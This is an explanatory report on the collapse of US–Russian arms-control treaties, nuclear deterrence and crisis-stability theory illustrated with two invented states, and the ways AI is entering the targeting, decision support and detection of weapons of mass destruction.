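# Weakening Arms Control, Open Wars and AI-Enabled Weapons of Mass Destruction

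## What are AI-enabled weapons of mass destruction, and what is arms control meant to do?

Weapons of mass destruction are nuclear, radiological, chemical and biological weapons, and any others of comparable destructive effect. An AI-enabled weapon of mass destruction is one whose making, targeting, protection or use depends partly on artificial intelligence. It need not be autonomous. A missile that officers aim and launch themselves counts if AI software located the target. Arms control means agreed limits on weapons or their use, usually between states that distrust one another. The Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026) reports that the American, Chinese and Russian armed forces are now building AI into their conventional forces and nuclear command systems. New START, the last treaty to limit American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, expired in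 February 2026, and the Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026) reported that no talks on a successor had begun.

The definition of weapons of mass destruction dates from 1948, when a United Nations commission on conventional armaments listed what the term covered. The UN Office for Disarmament Affairs' *New weapons of mass destruction; radiological weapons* (1990) reproduces the list: atomic explosives, "radioactive material weapons", lethal chemical and biological weapons, and any future weapon with similar destructive effect. Radioactive material weapons, which scatter radioactive substances with ordinary explosives, did not exist in 1948, and in 1990 the UN still knew of nobody producing them. People still argue about the open-ended last item because some writers want it to include large swarms of armed drones.

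The term "weapons of mass destruction" covers nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, which differ widely in how many people they can kill and how well people can be protected from them. Brookings' *Comparing Lethal Areas of Chemical, Biological, and Nuclear Weapons* (2016) gives rough death tolls for single attacks on unprotected people. A planeload of the nerve gas sarin kills hundreds. A small atomic bomb kills tens of thousands, and a large hydrogen bomb kills somewhere between half a million and two million. A planeload of anthrax spores can kill about as many as the hydrogen bomb, but only if the attacker spreads them very efficiently, which wind and weather make difficult to do reliably. The figures come from the Office of Technology Assessment's *Proliferation of Weapons of Mass Destruction* (1993), a study for the US Congress that doubted whether chemical weapons belonged in the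 category at all. Masks, shelters and timely warning can sharply reduce deaths from chemical or biological attacks but do little to protect a city from a nuclear blast.

Nuclear weapons are the hardest of the three to make, mainly because enriched uranium or plutonium is hard to obtain. Chemical and biological programmes use equipment that civilian industry also uses, which makes them cheaper and easier to hide. How often each type has been used matches neither how lethal it is nor how easy it is to make. Armies used gas heavily in the First World War, and Iraq's chemical attacks in its war with Iran in the 1980s caused some 50,000 Iranian casualties. The Global Challenges Foundation's *Global Catastrophic Risks 2026* (2026) reports that both government and opposition forces used chemical weapons in Syria's civil war. Nuclear weapons have been used in war twice, at Hiroshima and Nagasaki.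 Biological weapons have played almost no part in modern war, though Japan tried plague and other agents in occupied China and made thousands of its own soldiers ill.

### Four places where AI comes in

AI-assisted conventional strikes matter here because they can damage nuclear forces, even though the attacker uses no weapon of mass destruction. In June 2025 Ukraine attacked airfields across Russia with drones and damaged more than 40 strategic bombers, according to Wilfred Wan's Global Challenges Foundation chapter. Those bombers are part of Russia's nuclear force. Wan thinks AI probably had a part in training the drones.

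AI can also search for nuclear forces. For example, a program can check each day's satellite images of a whole country for the trucks that carry mobile missiles. This can cause alarm even if nobody fires a weapon, because the trucks' owner may conclude that they are no longer safe.

AI can also inform nuclear decisions through decision-support systems, software that gathers data and proposes assessments or actions to a human who decides. Suppose a president hears that missiles may be on their way, and the system presents four options. The Arms Control Association fears that these would leave out the more creative ways of avoiding a war. It also warns of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it properly, which is likely to be worse under stress.

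Lastly, AI may help people make these weapons or detect them. A chatbot might help a would-be maker overcome a technical setback, and an image-recognition program might help an inspector notice a building that a government never declared. Bajema and Zarka (2025) surveyed and interviewed weapons specialists over a year and concluded in *Revolution or Evolution?* that AI had not yet brought a revolution, because a maker still needs materials, facilities and expertise.

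### Two states and 800 missiles

Judging whether any of this makes nuclear war more likely depends on theory from the late 1950s, which is easiest to follow with numbers. Suppose two invented states, Arvia and Belmark, each have 400 nuclear missiles with one warhead apiece. Belmark's leaders want to deter Arvia, which means making its leaders expect to lose more than they could gain by attacking. They think the threat of 100 missiles in reply would be enough.

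Owning 400 may not be enough to deter Arvia, because Arvia might fire first at the missiles themselves. Strategists call an attack on an enemy's nuclear forces and their command "counterforce". Belmark therefore needs a second-strike capability, which is the ability to absorb a nuclear attack and still retaliate with devastating force. Wohlstetter (1958), in *The Delicate Balance of Terror*, argued that most commentators had overlooked this need. One journalist had supposed that ten hydrogen bombs on ten obsolete bombers would deter an enemy with ten thousand missiles. Wohlstetter put the chance that any one of those bombers would survive the attack, even dispersed and under heavy shelter, at about one in a million. He wrote that a retaliatory force must run safely and affordably in peacetime, survive the attack, receive a decision to retaliate, reach enemy territory, get through the defences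 and destroy its targets. AI most directly affects survival and the decision to retaliate.

Belmark's threshold of 100 missiles and the calculation behind it come from the economist Thomas Schelling. In *The strategy of conflict*, Schelling (1980) assumed that each attacking missile has an even chance of destroying its target. If Arvia fires all 400 of its missiles at Belmark's 400, it can expect to leave Belmark with 200, twice what Belmark needs. To reduce that to 100, Arvia would have to fire two missiles at every target, or 800. If Belmark had 800 missiles, Arvia would need three for each, or 2,400. In general, reducing a force of 100 × 2ᵏ missiles to 100 takes k × 100 × 2ᵏ attacking missiles, so the number needed for a disarming strike grows faster than the force it targets.

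However, the same arithmetic shows that smaller arsenals are not automatically safer. If each state had only 150 missiles, Arvia could bring Belmark down to its threshold by firing about 100 and still have 50 left.

Arvia could also become more dangerous without building more missiles. If each of its 400 missiles carried a second warhead, it would have 800 shots. If it kept single warheads but raised the chance of a kill from one-half to three-quarters, through better aim or better knowledge of where the targets are, 400 shots would again leave Belmark with 100. AI that finds nuclear forces would raise that chance without adding any missiles for anyone to count.

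Crisis stability means that neither side gains by striking first in a crisis. Suppose a border clash breaks out between Arvia and Belmark, and Arvia's leaders score peace as a loss of 0, being struck first as a loss of 100, and striking first as a loss of 60, since Belmark would still hit back. If p is the chance that Belmark is about to attack, waiting carries an average loss of 100p, so striking first looks better once p passes 60 per cent. If Arvia could disarm Belmark almost completely, the loss from striking first might be only 20, and striking would look better once p passed 20 per cent. If neither could disarm the other, striking first would be nearly as bad as being struck, and only near-certainty of an attack could justify it.

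Belmark's leaders can reason the same way. They know that Arvia is nervous, so they think an attack is more likely, which gives Arvia more reason to be nervous. Schelling (1958), in *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, examined whether this cycle could trap two players who both reason correctly. Jervis, in *Arms Control, Stability, and Causes of War*, pointed out that a state that prefers peace may still attack because it believes it will otherwise be attacked.

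The same fear can also lead states to build weapons outside a crisis, though more slowly. Belmark, worried about its missiles, builds 400 more with no aggressive purpose. Arvia's planners now see 800 missiles facing their 400, enough to disarm them, so they build more too. This is the security dilemma, which Jervis (1978) defined in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* as the problem that many of the ways a state makes itself safer make others less safe. His historical example is the Royal Navy before 1914. Britain needed a large fleet to protect its shipping, but the same fleet could seize Germany's colonies and trade in any quarrel. Arvia and Belmark have lost arms-race stability, a situation in which neither side feels driven to build more weapons.

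They could have avoided the race by buying different weapons. If Belmark had put its existing missiles on submarines, it would have become safer without gaining any power to disarm Arvia. *Reciprocal measures for arms stablization* (Schelling, 1960) argues that weapons that can punish a population but cannot hit the enemy's forces may be more stabilising, because they give nobody a reason to strike first.

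*Reclaiming Strategic Stability* (Acton, 2013) treats crisis instability and arms-race instability as one phenomenon on two timescales. A state that fears losing its nuclear forces to an attack may fire them within minutes, raise their alert level within hours, or build new ones over years. In August 1978, for example, the United States raised the alert level at five bomber bases and dispersed the aircraft after two Soviet missile submarines came unusually close to its east coast. Acton also thinks calculations based on missile numbers omit much, including panic, bad advice and garbled messages. He considers a frightened state more likely to use a few nuclear weapons as a warning than to try to destroy its opponent's nuclear forces. He also counts precise conventional weapons among the threats to nuclear forces, so AI-assisted conventional strikes are part of this subject.

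Some strategists distrust the whole approach. Payne and Dodge (2021), in *The Strategic Stability Dialogue*, object that its followers claimed to know in detail how deterrence works and used that supposed knowledge to sort weapons into stabilising and destabilising. Some wars also start because one side wants them. Jervis contrasts 1914, when threats and insecurity helped to bring on a war, with 1939, when conciliation did. If Arvia's leaders want Belmark's territory, reassuring them will not help. This is a good reason not to treat crisis stability as a complete theory of war, but crisis instability is still dangerous, because even an aggressor and its victim can stumble into a nuclear exchange that neither wanted.

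### What an agreement can do

In the early 1960s, Schelling and the political scientist Morton Halperin argued that potential enemies share interests even in military matters, and arms control starts from that claim. It differs from disarmament, which means reducing or eliminating a class of weapons, and it can even leave retaliatory forces stronger. Arvia and Belmark might want an agreement for any of five purposes.

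Arms control can cap the number of weapons each side holds. This addresses arms-race instability, because neither side has to build more weapons to guard against an increase the other has ruled out. According to Good Authority's *Good to Know* (2026), New START allowed each party 1,550 deployed warheads and 700 deployed missiles and heavy bombers. The level of the cap matters as much as having one. Arvia and Belmark, for example, would be safer in a crisis with 400 missiles each than with 150.

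An agreement can instead ban a weapon. If the weapon rewards the side that shoots first, the ban improves crisis stability. START II, which the United States and Russia signed in 1993 but never put into effect, would have banned land-based missiles with several warheads, which put their owners under pressure to "use or lose" them. A ban can also slow an arms race. The preamble to the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, quoted in Russia in Global Affairs, gives this as a reason for limiting missile defences, since a state facing such defences will want more missiles.

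Exchanging data mainly helps to restrain arms races, because planners who do not know what the other side has tend to buy for the worst case. It also helps in a crisis. Good Authority credits New START's openness with lowering the risk that one side would mistake ordinary military movements for nuclear mobilisation.

Many treaties allow inspections so that each side can check the numbers the other declares. New START gave each side 18 on-site inspections a year. Inspections are one part of verification, which also includes data exchanges and remote monitoring. Verification eases arms races by exposing cheating early enough for the other side to respond. The less cheating a state could survive, the more checking it needs. Belmark could overlook a few dozen hidden launchers in Arvia if it had 800 missiles of its own, but not if it had only 150.

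The fifth job, and the one that addresses crisis instability most directly, is to keep officials talking through hotlines, advance notice of missile tests and regular meetings. In the border clash, a believable call from Belmark's capital could lower Arvia's estimate of p within minutes, which no cap on missiles can do.

Arbatov (2019), in *Nuclear Deterrence*, holds that without such agreements deterrence feeds an endless arms race and any serious crisis between great powers will take them to the brink of war. The missile example supports a weaker claim. If Arvia answers Belmark's build-up and both stop at 800 missiles, neither can disarm the other, even without a treaty. But they will have spent a great deal of money and gone through a dangerous period to get there, and each will have only its spies' reports to tell it where the other stopped.

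The main treaties differ widely in how much checking they allow. The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors. A party that suspects another of breaking the treaty can consult it or ask the UN Security Council to investigate (United Nations, 2025). The years below are when states first signed each treaty.

| Treaty | Subject | Year | Parties | Inspections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geneva Protocol | Use of chemical and biological weapons in war | 1925 | More than 140 states | No |
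| Non-Proliferation Treaty | Spread of nuclear weapons | 1968 | About 190 states | Yes: safeguards, the International Atomic Energy Agency's checks against diversion of nuclear material to weapons |
| Biological Weapons Convention | Ban on biological and toxin weapons | 1972 | About 190 states | No |
| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty | Defences against long-range missiles | 1972 | United States, Soviet Union | No: each side relied on its own satellites |
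| Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty | Ban on ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km | 1987 | United States, Soviet Union | Yes |
| Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe | Tanks, artillery, aircraft and other conventional arms | 1990 | 30 NATO and former Soviet-bloc states | Yes |
| START I | Long-range nuclear weapons | 1991 | United States, Soviet Union (later Russia, Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine) | Yes |
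| Chemical Weapons Convention | Ban on chemical weapons | 1993 | More than 190 states | Yes |
| Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty | Ban on nuclear test explosions | 1996 | More than 180 signatories; not in force | Worldwide sensors; on-site inspections only after entry into force |
| New START | Long-range nuclear weapons | 2010 | United States, Russia | Yes: 18 a year for each side |

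## Which nuclear and conventional arms agreements have ended, and what was lost with each?

Between 2002 and 2026, the United States and Russia lost five agreements that had limited their forces or opened them to outside observation. Governments withdrew from four of them: the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, the Treaty on Open Skies and the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe. The fifth, New START, expired on 5 February 2026, the last day its terms allowed, with nothing to replace it.

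### Four treaties that governments left

The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, as amended in 1974, allowed each side one defended site with no more than 100 interceptors. It limited missile defenses because they can make a first strike more attractive. A country that first destroyed most of its rival's missiles would need to intercept only the few that were left. President George W. Bush took the United States out of the treaty in June 2002, arguing that it kept the country from defending itself against small missile attacks by terrorists or hostile states. Russia responded the next day by abandoning START II, which would have banned land-based missiles with multiple warheads.

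American missile defences are still far too small to stop a large Russian attack, but Russia has developed weapons to evade them. One is the Burevestnik, a nuclear-powered cruise missile. Russia tested it in October 2025 over a claimed 14,000 kilometres, according to Kristensen and Korda's *World nuclear forces* (2026), a chapter in the yearbook of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI). They think the missile is probably several years from service. The Trump administration now plans a much larger shield called Golden Dome, at an estimated cost of $1.2 trillion, according to SIPRI's *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026).

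The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty banned a class of ground-launched missiles, whether nuclear or conventional. These missiles could reach targets in Europe within minutes, which left leaders very little time to think. The United States and the Soviet Union destroyed 2,692 of them by 1991. From 2014 the United States accused Russia of breaking the treaty with a new cruise missile. Russia denied this and said that American missile-defence launchers in Europe broke the treaty. The United States left in August 2019. RAND's *New START’s Expiration Will Make the World Less Safe* (2026) attributes the withdrawal partly to China, which had never joined the treaty and had built a formidable force of these missiles while the United States could have none.

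The loss of this treaty is the easiest to see on a battlefield. Russia has fired conventionally armed Oreshnik missiles at Ukraine, most recently in May 2026. The Oreshnik is an intermediate-range missile that can also carry nuclear warheads, and SIPRI reports that Russia has started building a base for it in Belarus. However, if the American accusation was right, Russia had begun to violate the ban years before the treaty ended.

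The Open Skies Treaty let its 34 members fly unarmed aircraft with agreed cameras over one another's territory at short notice, and any member could obtain the pictures. It did not limit weapons. The United States left in November 2020, complaining that Russia restricted flights over Kaliningrad and near the Georgian border. Russia left in December 2021 because it feared that America's allies would go on passing their pictures to Washington. The United States lost little information because its satellites have better cameras. Smaller European states without such satellites lost their independent view of Russian bases.

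The Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe aimed to make a massed surprise attack impossible. It allowed NATO and the Soviet bloc 20,000 tanks each, with similar caps on armoured vehicles, artillery, combat aircraft and attack helicopters, and its members destroyed or converted more than 70,000 pieces of equipment. The caps made less sense once the Soviet bloc had dissolved and its former members began joining NATO. In 1999 the parties signed a revised version with a limit for each country, but NATO members would not ratify it until Russia withdrew its troops from Georgia and Moldova. Russia suspended its participation in 2007 and left in November 2023, and NATO members then suspended theirs. For the fourteen years before its full-scale invasion of Ukraine, Russia sent its neighbours no treaty data on its tanks and admitted no treaty inspectors to count them. The 2007 suspension could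 plausibly have contributed to the invasion, but the formal exit could not, because it came 21 months after the invasion began.

### What New START limited and revealed

New START limited each side to 1,550 deployed warheads, 700 deployed missiles and bombers, and 800 launchers and bombers in total, including those not deployed. According to *The Aftermath*, an analysis by the Federation of American Scientists, the cap of 800 kept either side from holding a large reserve of empty launchers that it could quickly fill. The treaty counted each bomber as one warhead, although some bombers can carry up to 20.

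Twice a year the two governments exchanged data on their missiles, launchers and bombers, including their locations. Between exchanges they notified each other when, for example, a missile left its factory or moved to another base. By early 2023 they had sent more than 25,000 of these notices and carried out 328 inspections. The rules were so detailed that they covered inspectors' equipment, including flashlights and "two rolls of adhesive tape", according to *Nukes Without Limits* (2026), a set of interviews by the Council on Foreign Relations.

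On ten of its 18 yearly visits, a side could go to a base with deployed weapons, choose a missile and count the warheads on it. The other side had hundreds of missiles and never knew which one the inspectors would choose. Suppose that one missile in five carried more warheads than declared. Each visit would have a one-in-five chance of detecting this. The chance that all ten would miss it is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11 per cent, which leaves roughly a 90 per cent chance of discovery within a year.

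Inspections stopped in March 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. In February 2023 President Vladimir Putin suspended Russia's participation in the treaty. He said that Russia would return only if the United States stopped supporting Ukraine, and that future talks must also cover the French and British arsenals. Russia stopped sending data and notices, and the United States did the same. A senior Russian diplomat said that even warnings of missile tests would end (Isachenkov, 2023, *Russia stops sharing missile test info with US, opens drills*). Russia soon clarified that it would keep giving notice of launches under a separate 1988 agreement, and CFR wrote in February 2026 that both sides still did so.

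The treaty's limits outlasted its verification measures. After the suspension, the US State Department repeatedly judged that Russia had not gone far above the limits. Its 2024 report, quoted by FAS, found that Russia was "probably close" to the warhead limit for much of the year and "may have exceeded" it by a small number for part of the year.

In September 2025 Putin offered to observe New START's limits for one more year, without any verification. According to *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty* (Liang, 2026), President Donald Trump told a reporter that this sounded like a good idea, but his government never formally replied. On the day the treaty expired, Trump called instead for a "new, improved, and modernized Treaty". Axios reported that negotiators in Abu Dhabi had discussed an informal six-month extension. The Kremlin confirmed those discussions, but American officials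 did not. Foreign Minister Sergey Lavrov then told the Russian parliament that Russia would stay within the old limits for as long as the United States did.

Half a year later the two governments were still not negotiating. *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026), in the Russian daily Kommersant, cites a source who saw no point in further Russian initiatives. In late September the Kremlin's spokesman said talks should have begun "yesterday" (DeCamp, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’*, 2026). In November Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping agreed in Shenzhen to hold a dialogue on nuclear risks, but their statement set out no steps towards limits (Arms Control Today, *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction*, 2026).

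### How many warheads could each side add, and how fast?

Both countries reduced their deployed forces partly by taking warheads off missiles and storing them. They can put many of those warheads back, which specialists call "uploading". The estimates below come from FAS.

| Where the warheads would go | United States: possible addition | How fast | Russia: possible addition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Land-based missiles | Up to 400 | Slow and costly; reloading 50 empty silos would take several years | About 400 |
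| Submarine missiles | 400 to 500 realistically, 800 to 900 in theory | Many months, as each submarine returns to port | 200 to 300 |
| Bombers | Up to 800 | Days or weeks for the hundreds of weapons already at bomber bases | Hundreds, relatively quickly |

If both sides added every warhead they could, their deployed arsenals would nearly double, which FAS thinks highly unlikely. A submarine whose missiles all carry eight warheads, for instance, cannot make a small strike. Some American land-based missiles would also need new hardware before they could carry several warheads, as TWZ's *What the Sunset of Key U.S.-Russia Nuclear Deal Could Mean* explains. The US Navy could also reopen the missile tubes it sealed to comply with New START, four of the 24 on each of its 14 submarines. Congress has set aside $62 million to start reopening these 56 tubes, though the work may take years.

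The quickest increase, loading the bombers, has little to do with the end of New START. The United States chose to take its bombers off alert in 1992, and reloading them would not have broken the treaty's limit because a full bomber counted as one warhead. The treaty did stop both sides from adding hundreds of warheads to their missiles. Extra warheads on land-based missiles do the most harm to crisis stability, for the reasons that led to START II.

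Liang reports that Rose Gottemoeller, who led the American team that negotiated New START, told the Senate in February 2026 that Russia could pull ahead quickly if the United States started such a race. The table shows that Russia has no more room on its missiles than the United States has, so her warning is mainly about speed.

### The Non-Proliferation Treaty and the test ban

The Non-Proliferation Treaty remains in force for 191 parties, but in May 2026 its review conference ended without an agreed document for the third time in a row. Russia blocked agreement in 2022 over the Ukrainian nuclear power plant its troops occupied, and the United States blocked it in 2015 over a proposed conference on a Middle East free of weapons of mass destruction.

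The main obstacle to consensus at the 2026 NPT Review Conference was a sentence declaring that Iran "can never seek, develop or acquire any nuclear weapons". Flatoff and Kimball (2026) report in *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* that the American delegation insisted on keeping it. Iran rejected the sentence and objected that the draft no longer condemned American and Israeli attacks on Iranian nuclear sites under international safeguards. The conference president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, saw no consensus and never put the text forward for adoption.

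Even with agreement on Iran, the conference would have adopted a rather empty document. The five nuclear-weapon states that the treaty recognises disagreed about almost everything else, but they worked together to remove specific disarmament commitments from the text. According to the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026), the final draft no longer mentioned a successor to New START, no first use, halting the production of nuclear explosive material or keeping nuclear weapons under human control.

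Most members agreed to forgo nuclear weapons in return for a promise that the five nuclear-weapon states would work towards disarmament, and the conference's failure gave them less reason to believe it. The failure did not change any party's legal duties or reduce the powers of International Atomic Energy Agency inspectors. Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) points out that the treaty has a better record than its conferences, since far fewer states have nuclear weapons than analysts in the 1960s feared.

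The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty has never entered into force, because nine of the 44 states whose ratification it requires have either not ratified it or withdrawn their ratification. The United States and China have signed but not ratified it, and Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023. Even so, no state except North Korea has openly tested a nuclear weapon since 1998. In October 2025 Trump said that the United States would resume testing "on an equal basis" with others. The energy secretary and the head of the US nuclear weapons agency reportedly doubted that this was feasible (Arms Control Today, *China Signals Continuity in Nuclear Policy Paper*).

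The day after New START expired, the United States accused China of secretly carrying out a nuclear test on 22 June 2020. Christopher Yeaw, an assistant secretary of state, later cited a magnitude 2.75 tremor that a station in Kazakhstan had recorded. He said it looked like a single explosion and did not resemble mining, according to the Tribune Chronicle's *US sheds light on its allegation of Chinese nuclear test* (2026). China called the charge groundless and a pretext for American tests.

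The public evidence is inconclusive. The organisation that runs the treaty's worldwide sensors says they detected two very small events 12 seconds apart, more than 100 kilometres from China's old test site, but that the data cannot show what caused them. Its network can identify nuclear explosions of about 500 tonnes of TNT or more, according to the Arms Control Association's *The End of New START and What’s Next?* (2026). The United States alleges a blast of about 10 tons, roughly one-fiftieth of that, and American officials say China muffled it, which would make it even harder to identify.

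In October 2026 the American mission to the United Nations called the ban "an unverifiable treaty". That is fair for explosions this small if sensors are the only means of checking, but the treaty also provides for on-site inspections, which could help settle such disputes. Inspections cannot begin until states including China and the United States ratify the treaty. The two governments have been talking quietly, and CNN reported that they had discussed visits to each other's nuclear sites, though Chinese officials denied proposing any, according to Arms Control Today's *Nuclear-Weapon States Consult as Trump Talks Denuclearization* (2026).

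### Landmines and cluster munitions

The 1997 Mine Ban Treaty bans its members from using, making or keeping anti-personnel mines. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania left it in December 2025, Finland in January 2026 and Poland in February 2026. All five border Russia, which never joined the treaty and has mined large parts of Ukraine. Norway also borders Russia and has stayed in. Ukraine announced in 2025 that it was suspending its obligations, although the treaty does not let a state at war complete a withdrawal until the war ends.

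In March 2025, Lithuania became the first country to leave the Convention on Cluster Munitions. These weapons scatter small bombs over a wide area, and many of the bombs fail to explode on impact but can go off later when someone picks them up or steps on them. The United States never joined the convention, and in February 2026 the Arms Control Association objected to a reported American purchase of $210 million worth of cluster munitions from an Israeli state company.

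Neither weapon threatens nuclear forces, so these departures do not directly affect the chance of nuclear war. The states that left had accepted a ban that Russia, their most dangerous neighbour, had refused, and they tolerated this until Russia invaded Ukraine. Their departure suggests that bans the main adversary has not joined are especially fragile in wartime, which matters for any proposal to restrict military AI without Russia, China or the United States.

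### Fewer warheads, but more that can be used

Kristensen and Korda estimate that the nine nuclear-armed states had 12,187 warheads in January 2026. About 9,745 were in military stockpiles, available for use. Most of the others were retired and waiting to be dismantled. Of the usable warheads, 4,012 were deployed with missiles and aircraft, and between 2,100 and 2,200 of those were on high alert, nearly all Russian or American.

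The total number of nuclear warheads has fallen every year for decades, and it fell again in 2025, from 12,241. But the usable stockpile rose by about 130 that year. The total still fell because Russia and the United States are dismantling retired warheads, and the number outside the usable stockpiles dropped by about 185. SIPRI expects the total to start rising within a few years because dismantling is slowing and deployment is speeding up.

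Part of the increase of 130 comes from a reassessment of Russia's stockpile, based on better information about weapons that it may already have had. China's arsenal grew from about 600 warheads to 620, and RAND says it has more than doubled over the past five years. China has more launchers for long-range land-based missiles than either Russia or the United States, and the Pentagon believes that it has loaded more than 100 missiles into three new silo fields. But Kristensen and Korda think that at most about 34 of its warheads were deployed, with nearly all the others in storage. If China passed 1,000 warheads by 2030, it would still have about a quarter as many as Russia or the United States has now.

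Estimates of nuclear arsenals are likely to become less accurate. Until 2023, anyone could compare the estimates with the totals that Russia and the United States declared under New START. Britain stopped publishing figures for its stockpile in 2021, and France announced in March 2026 that it would add warheads and stop disclosing how many it had.

### Has losing the treaties made nuclear war more likely?

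American officials argue that New START had become outdated. Liang reports that Thomas DiNanno, the under secretary of state for arms control, complained that it did not account for Russia's large lead in short-range nuclear weapons or China's build-up. One speaker at a hearing of the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) said the treaty belonged to a "bygone era". Austin Long, a former Pentagon official, told CFR that he favoured putting somewhat more warheads on existing missiles because China's expansion gives the United States more targets to cover.

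How many more warheads the United States needs in response to China's nuclear buildup depends on what the warheads are for. If the United States wants to be able to destroy China's missiles in their silos, it needs more warheads whenever China digs more silos. If it only wants to be able to retaliate, it mainly needs enough of its warheads to survive an attack, and most of its submarine force would survive one. The Arms Control Association thinks the existing force is more than enough to deter any adversary. Jane Vaynman, a former State Department adviser, doubts that an increase would achieve even its own aims, since Russia and China could respond with increases of their own.

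There is a good case for a wider treaty, but that does not mean the United States is better off with no treaty while it waits. China says it will not negotiate limits while its arsenal is so much smaller, and FAS finds it unclear what Washington would offer in return. Another year under the old caps would have done the United States little harm. It needs many months to add warheads to its submarines anyway, and it could have used the year to prepare. The best objection to Putin's offer is that it included no inspections, so the United States would have had to check Russia's compliance with satellites and spies. But it has to rely on them now too, without a Russian promise to keep to the caps.

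Other sceptics doubt that treaties do much. The strategist Colin Gray argued that arms control fails when it is most needed, because hostile states cannot reach agreements, and is hardly needed between states friendly enough to reach them. Much of the recent record supports him. Russia suspended New START because of Ukraine, and China broke off nuclear talks with the United States in 2024 over arms sales to Taiwan. China began its build-up, and Britain decided in 2021 to raise its warhead ceiling, while New START was in force, so the treaty's expiry cannot have caused either. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026) links Russia's modernisation, nuclear threats and war in Ukraine to the recent French, British and American decisions to enlarge their arsenals.

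However, enemies have sometimes cooperated on nuclear weapons even when relations were very bad. In 1985, with their arsenals near their Cold War peak, the United States and the Soviet Union worked together to make that year's Non-Proliferation Treaty conference succeed, according to Chatham House. New START's last three years also fit poorly with Gray's view. Relations were dreadful and there were no inspections, yet both sides stayed at or near 1,550 warheads. Two hostile states can apparently keep to an agreed limit for a while, since each has a reason to stay below it as long as the other seems to.

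The end of inspections is the best evidence that something important was lost. Michael Elliott, who represented the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff in the New START negotiations, told CFR that without inspections, the ranges in intelligence estimates will widen and commanders will ask for more weapons. Suppose analysts who once put Russia's deployed warheads between 1,500 and 1,550 can now say only that there are between 1,400 and 1,900. A cautious planner will prepare for 1,900, so the United States has a reason to buy more weapons even if Russia has not added any warheads. Russian planners will then respond to what the United States buys.

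There are already signs of this uncertainty. In 2024 the State Department could not tell whether Russia had exceeded the limit, a question inspectors used to help answer. Estimates can be far off for short-range nuclear weapons, which no treaty has ever capped or opened to inspection. In 2020 the United States predicted a significant increase in Russia's stock of these weapons, but SIPRI reports that it has still not happened. This also counts against the most pessimistic forecasts, because Russia did not make that increase even though no treaty prevented it.

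RAND expects no immediate arms race, because both governments seem more confident than they were in the Cold War that their forces would survive a first strike. It is more worried about misjudgement, in peacetime and in crises. That seems right for the first few years, since adding warheads takes months or years and a misunderstanding can do damage within hours. New START also forbade each side to interfere with the satellites that the other used to check compliance, which gave both some assurance about their warning systems. CFR notes that if a warning satellite stopped working today, analysts could suspect that an attack was under way.

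## How do great-power rivalry and open wars change the risk that these weapons are used?

The loss of limits and inspections matters most when nuclear-armed states are fighting, and lately they have fought more often. SIPRI (2026) counted six armed conflicts between states in 2025, twice as many as in 2024. Nuclear-armed states took part in four of them: Russia and North Korea against Ukraine, Israel and the United States against Iran, India against Pakistan, and Pakistan against Afghanistan. Only the conflict between India and Pakistan had nuclear-armed states on both sides. Nobody used a nuclear weapon in any of them.

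### Five paths to nuclear use

Open wars raise the risk of nuclear use because a government that is losing a conventional war might fire one or a few nuclear weapons to frighten its enemy into stopping. NATO planned for such strikes during the Cold War in case Soviet tanks broke through its defenses, and Pakistan has built short-range nuclear missiles to deter an Indian invasion. In *Strategic Stability in a Three-Nuclear-Peer World*, a paper for the conservative Heritage Foundation, Peters (2026) considers a regional nuclear war more likely than a nuclear exchange between the great powers' homelands, but he warns that a regional war could grow into such an exchange.

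Pre-emption means striking because an enemy attack seems imminent. Arvia's leaders did better to strike once they thought the chance of an attack from Belmark was above a certain level. In a real war, that estimate will rise as the enemy disperses its launchers and raises its alert level. Conventional bombing may also destroy some of a country's nuclear forces, which gives that country more reason to fire the rest early.

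A state may also misread what its enemy is doing. Many missiles can carry either a nuclear or a conventional warhead, and the target state can't be sure which until the missile lands. SIPRI names this entanglement of nuclear and conventional forces as one of the two most destabilising developments in current arsenals, alongside the spread of missiles with several warheads. Wan writes in *Multi-Domain Escalation Risk* that attacks in space and cyberspace are especially easy to misjudge because states have so little shared experience of them. Advance notice helps prevent such mistakes. In November 2024, Russia used a channel that exists to prevent nuclear misunderstandings to warn the United States about half an hour before it first fired an Oreshnik at Ukraine.

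In March 2022, during peacetime, India accidentally fired a cruise missile into Pakistan. The missile was unarmed and hurt nobody, and Pakistan did not retaliate. If the same accident had happened during the fighting of May 2025, Pakistani officers would have had far less reason to believe that it was a mistake.

The slowest way a war can raise the risk of nuclear use is by convincing a government without nuclear weapons, or its neighbours, that they need them. The added danger then lasts for decades.

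A measure that reduces one risk can increase another. Putting missiles on high alert protects them from a surprise attack but leaves less time to recognise a false alarm. Bombing a country's nuclear programme may delay a new arsenal but also give its government a stronger motive to build one.

### Can nuclear weapons make small wars more likely?

In 1965 the political scientist Glenn Snyder argued that if two sides are confident that neither will start a nuclear war, they may feel freer to fight smaller ones. This is now called the stability-instability paradox. Suppose the leaders of one state, Arvia, want a valley in another, Belmark. They value it at 2, on a scale where a nuclear strike on Arvia is a loss of 100. If they think an invasion has a 5 per cent chance of ending in such a strike, the average loss is 5, so they do not invade. Then both states move their missiles to submarines,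 so that neither has a reason to fire early. Arvia's leaders may now put the chance of a strike at 1 per cent. The average loss falls to 1, which is less than the value of the valley, so invading looks worthwhile to them.

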